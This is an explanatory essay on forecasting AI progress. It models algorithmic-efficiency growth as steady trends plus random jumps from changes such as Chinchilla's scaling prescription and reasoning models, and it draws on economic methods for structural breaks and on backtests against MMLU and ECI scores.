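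Four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 1.14 changes a year, so the chance of no change in three years could be anywhere from 70% to 3%. A forecaster can average over the possible rates instead of choosing one. If the rate follows a gamma distribution with shape 4 and mean 0.44 changes a year, the chance of no change in three years is (9/12)⁴, or 32%.

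The answer also depends on what counts as a change.

| What counts | Changes | Years | Rate per year | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 26% |
| Only changes to an existing prescription, so not Kaplan's | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 28% |
| Only Hoffmann's prescription and reasoning | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | 51% |
| All four, with RL and longer reasoning counted separately, plus sparse models | 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 14% |
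| Only kinks in overall AI trends after 2010 | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 83% |

The last row follows Astral Codex Ten, which describes only two kinks in the history of AI, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024. The 2010 kink isn't counted because it marks the start of the period. Any of these definitions is acceptable, but the forecaster has to use the same one for the rate of changes and for their sizes.

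A new discovery is also ambiguous evidence about how soon the next one will come. Nardo compared language models before Chinchilla to a marathon runner with untied shoelaces, whose halfway time is more impressive once you notice the laces. One reader replied that anyone can tie a shoelace, but research can stall for years. Another said that finding a large improvement shows such improvements exist, but also leaves one fewer to find. The example therefore keeps the rate of discovery constant.

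The example takes its sizes from the compute-equivalent gain of each past change. Hoffmann's prescription gets 1.7, the estimate for PaLM. Overtraining gets 0.6, the figure for 200 tokens per parameter. Reasoning gets 9, from Epoch's illustration for GPT-5. Kaplan's prescription gets 1 because nobody has measured its gain over earlier practice. The gains multiply to about nine, nearly all of it from reasoning.

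### Counting each change once

The historical trend in efficiency growth already includes the jumps that happened during the period it covers. A forecast that adds random jumps on top of that trend therefore counts them twice.

Suppose the forecaster's threefold yearly growth in efficiency comes from the same nine years as the four changes. Efficiency then grew 3⁹-fold in total, or about 19,700-fold. The changes contributed a factor of nine, which leaves 3⁷, or about 2,190, for everything else. Spread over nine years, that is 2.35-fold a year. In general,

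steady growth = g / P^(1/T)

where g is the measured yearly growth, P is the product of the gains from changes in the period, and T is its length in years.

A forecaster who kept the full threefold growth and added the jumps would overestimate effective compute by a factor of about 2.1 after three years. For a target twelve orders of magnitude away, as in Cotra's forecast, the predicted date would be about a year too early.

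P should include only changes that the data cover. Ho and colleagues' estimate of threefold yearly growth uses models from 2012 to 2023, so it includes the gain from Hoffmann's prescription but not the gain from reasoning. Removing the prescription's factor of 1.7 over those 11 years lowers yearly growth only from 3 to 2.86. A forecaster can therefore start from the threefold estimate and add future jumps as large as the one from reasoning with little double counting.

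In a 2020 passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra similarly separates steady, incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress, which makes it feasible to train a transformative model when that had been practically impossible. Chinchilla fits neither category well, because it was too abrupt to be incremental and much too small to be a breakthrough. A forecaster who has only those two categories must still assign such a change to one of them, and may carelessly count it in both.

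### Simulating the next three years

Each run of the simulation draws a steady growth rate, a number of prescription changes, and a factor for each change, chosen from the factors of the four past changes. The steady rate has a median of 2.35-fold a year and an 80% range of 1.7 to 3.3. Suppose a run draws the median rate and one change with a factor of 9. Over three years, the steady rate gives 13-fold growth, and with the change efficiency grows 117-fold in total.

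A computer would repeat this thousands of times, but the example is simple enough to calculate the distribution directly. The table compares that distribution with two alternatives that have the same proportional uncertainty about the yearly rate.

| Forecast of efficiency growth by December 2029 | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trend of threefold a year | 27-fold | 10 to 76 |
| Steady growth plus random changes | 20-fold | 5 to 225 |
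| Plain trend plus random changes, which counts them twice | 42-fold | 10 to 470 |

With 47-fold growth in physical compute, the middle row gives a median of about 950-fold growth in effective compute and an 80% range of about 220-fold to 10,500-fold. The median is somewhat lower than the plain trend's 1,260-fold.

The median is lower than the plain trend because the historical average includes the large gain from reasoning, and there is a 72% chance of no similar gain in the next three years. The forecast gives only a 42% chance of beating the plain trend, but about a 9% chance of beating it by more than a factor of ten.

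If reasoning gave only a threefold gain across all the tasks the forecaster cares about, the top of the range falls from 225 to about 115. The geometric mean of the efficiency gain also depends on the rate of prescription changes, and is 16-fold at one end of that rate's confidence interval and 85-fold at the other.

With these numbers, jumps contribute more uncertainty to the forecast than the steady rate does for about the first eight years, and less after that. The spread that jumps add to the logarithm of the forecast grows with the square root of time, because good and bad luck partly cancel, while the effect of an error in the steady rate grows in proportion to time.

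### Fixed rates and unforeseen methods

Bio Anchors was a long forecast, so by this reasoning it needed a range for the steady rate more than it needed jumps. Hobbhahn (2022) made this criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, arguing that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for hardware and algorithmic growth instead of distributions that change over time.

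Hobbhahn also ran the model with his own estimates. He shortened the time algorithms take to double in efficiency from 2–3.5 years to 1.3–1.6 years, lowered the compute requirement and changed the weights on the anchors. These changes moved the median from about 2052 to about 2036. His personal forecast was later, around 2041, and more spread out, partly because he added uncertainty by hand that the model lacked.

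His correction was still too small. A doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years means growth of 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, and the later estimate was threefold. His one change towards longer timelines, slower progress in hardware, was probably also a mistake, as he wrote in 2023. He had thought hard about the problem and moved in the right direction, but his range was still too narrow, which is a good argument for wide distributions. Astral Codex Ten adds that with distributions in place, a formal sensitivity analysis could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the 2026 median.

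Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had a more basic objection. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argues that knowledge usually only accumulates, so thirty years of actively looking for ways to build AI with less compute will turn up some that today's forecasters can't name. He thinks these methods will use compute differently rather than do Cotra's calculation more efficiently, and a smooth rate of efficiency gains can't represent that.

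He supports this by extrapolating the smooth rate backwards. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, methods from before 2017 should match GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and methods from 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He finds both conclusions absurd. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 91-fold for 2017, which supports him on language models. It is also doubtful that the 2006 methods could have reached professional-level Go with any amount of compute.

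The simulation has this problem too, because it only redraws past factors, the largest of which is ninefold. A forecaster who takes Yudkowsky seriously can give some changes a much larger factor. If one change in ten had a factor of 100, there would be a 12% chance of at least one such change within three years.

The argument implies that human-level AI will arrive sooner than forecast, but it doesn't give a date. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, and by the same reasoning he should have expected it even sooner. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and gives it some weight. His guesses about particular methods were also poor. He did not expect mixtures of experts to lead anywhere, but they are now standard in large open models. He also suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer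 on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the Biological Anchors report explicitly doesn't make about how developers will build transformative AI.

The record since then mostly favours simple trends. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten found no shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict. Scaling laws had mostly held, and Cotra had mostly been right to expect smooth, measurable progress, though she had the rate wrong. Yudkowsky was right in a different way. He had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, and the first now looks likely.

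For a forecast that runs to 2040 or beyond, a simple trend with a realistic range for its rate is hard to improve on. But a company deciding how much computing capacity to order for 2028, or a regulator setting a threshold for the next two years, can't wait for the jumps to average out.

### What economists do about breaks

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades because recessions and policy changes regularly break the relationships in their models. They call a sudden change in the average level or growth of a series a *location shift*. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) assume that every forecasting model is wrong in some unknown way and that unexpected shifts will occur, and they aim to limit the repeated errors that follow. One common method is to add the latest forecast error to the next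 forecast, which brings the forecast back in line with the data after a shift but makes it noisier.

The simulation takes the idea of random future breaks from *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* by Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004). They split US Treasury bill rates from 1947 to 1997 at six breaks into seven periods, and treated each period's parameters as draws from a common distribution. After a new break, the next parameters are another draw from that distribution. Their forecast averages the versions with and without new breaks, giving the no-break version less weight at longer horizons.

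Pesaran and colleagues' forecasts for 1998 to 2002 had a typical error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three ordinary methods. Rates fell sharply after 2000, and the model that allowed for no new breaks did badly from then on. But all the forecasts started from December 1997, so this is effectively one test, in a period that happened to contain a break. The team also had six breaks and fifty years of monthly data to learn from, far more than anyone has for AI.

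A forecaster also has to decide how much past data to use. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that discarding everything from before the last break is often a mistake. Older data bias the estimate but also make it less noisy. They help most if the break was small, if few data points follow it, or if the series became noisier at the break.

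When the size and date of the break are uncertain, the forecaster can make the same forecast using data from several starting dates and average the results. The table gives an example based on formulas and results in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010). The example has 100 observations, and any break comes 20 observations before the end. The errors are average squared errors, in units where the unavoidable noise is 1.

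| Data used | Error with no break | Error after a break as large as the typical noise |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 observations | 1.01 | 1.65 |
| Average over many starting dates | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Only the last 20 observations | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Averaging adds almost no error if there was no break and removes over half of the avoidable error if there was one. Using only the last 20 observations reduces error even more after a break, but the forecaster has to know when the break happened. When Pesaran and Pick estimated the date from the data, averaging was more accurate for breaks up to three quarters the size of the noise and less accurate only for breaks as large as the noise.

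The large break in the ECI in 2024 is a reason to give recent data more weight, but there are only about two years of data since then, so some of the older scores are worth keeping. The best score reached 162 points with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its average rise to that point was 10 points a year starting from GPT-3.5 in March 2022, 16 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 14 from GPT-5 in August 2025. Extended to June 2029, these rates give about 192, 210 and 205 points, averaging a little over 202. Slopes between two models are crude, but the 18-point spread shows how much the starting date matters.

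### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Yudkowsky predicts that somebody in 2040 will say everything since 2020 happened on trend, but he says nobody can know beforehand which trend they will pick. A forecaster can guard against picking the trend afterwards by writing down, before the evidence comes in, what would change the forecast and in which direction. Hilton and Kokotajlo's disagreement over Chinchilla showed that the direction needs particular care.

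For the example, the list could look like this:

| Evidence | Change to the forecast | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent teams reach the same loss with much less compute by splitting it differently | Multiply efficiency by the measured gain once and leave the steady rate alone | Earlier for a fixed level of performance |
| Another prescription change in 2027 | Raise the rate from 4 in 9 years to 5 in 10 | Slightly earlier, on top of the change's own effect |
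| No prescription change in 2027 | Lower the rate to 4 in 10 years | Slightly later |
| RL reaches half of total training compute | Stop assuming that RL can grow faster than the whole budget | Later |
| Training sets stop growing while compute keeps growing | Switch to the prescription with limited text | Later |
| The best ECI score is more than ten points off its trend | Add the difference to later forecasts | Towards the surprise |

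The list omits one year's efficiency figures because a single year is too little data to distinguish the plain trend, which predicts threefold growth, from the steady part alone, which predicts 2.35-fold. Even with more than a decade of data, Ho and colleagues' estimate had a 95% range of about 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year.

### Two tests on old data

A forecaster can check the method by applying it only to data from before a chosen date and comparing the forecast with what happened. A cutoff of February 2022, just before Chinchilla, leaves very little data. The best MMLU score had risen from 43.9% with GPT-3 in mid-2020 to 60.0% with Gopher in December 2021. A straight line through the log-odds of those two scores predicts 65% for June 2022 and 74% for June 2023. The actual best scores were about 68% and 86%.

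The plain trend nearly accounted for Chinchilla, then missed GPT-4 by 12 points. Adding random prescription changes to the forecast would have helped little. Based on one change in about four years, Kaplan's, the method gives a 27% chance of another by June 2023. Nobody had measured how much difference a change made, so a forecaster would have had reason to widen the range but no way to tell by how much.

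In June 2024, the best ECI score was 130. Scores had risen 8 points a year before April 2024, so the plain trend gives 146 for June 2026. For the method with random changes, the only measured effect of a prescription change is Chinchilla's 7-point lead over Gopher. Removing those 7 points from the trend leaves steady growth of about 5 points a year. Three changes in six and a half years imply an average of 0.92 changes over the next two years, each adding 7 points. The average forecast is again about 146, but with a longer upper tail. Both forecasts in the table include a standard error of 5 points for everything else.

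| | Plain trend | Steady growth plus random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for June 2026 | 146 | 146 |
| Chance given to a score of 162 or more | 0.07% | 4% |
| Probability density at the actual score of 162, relative to the plain trend | 1 | 18 |
| Probability density if the score had been 146, relative to the plain trend | 1 | 0.6 |

By the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecast for the probability it gave to what happened, random changes gain 2.9 points when a surprise like this comes and lose 0.5 when the trend holds. They are worth including if such surprises come in more than about one two-year period in seven. (The test flatters both forecasts a little, because Epoch built the index later and nobody in June 2024 had these scores.)

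Even in the better forecast, the actual result fell in the top 5% of predicted outcomes. That forecast treated each change as a one-off jump, whereas reasoning models also raised the yearly rate of improvement. Pesaran and colleagues' method allows for this, because a break can change every parameter, including the trend. But a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no earlier change in the ECI's slope to use in estimating the size of the next one.

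The ten-point rule would have helped sooner. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, 11 points above the plain trend's forecast of 139. Adding those 11 points to the June 2026 forecast raises it from 146 to 157 and cuts its error from 16 points to 5.
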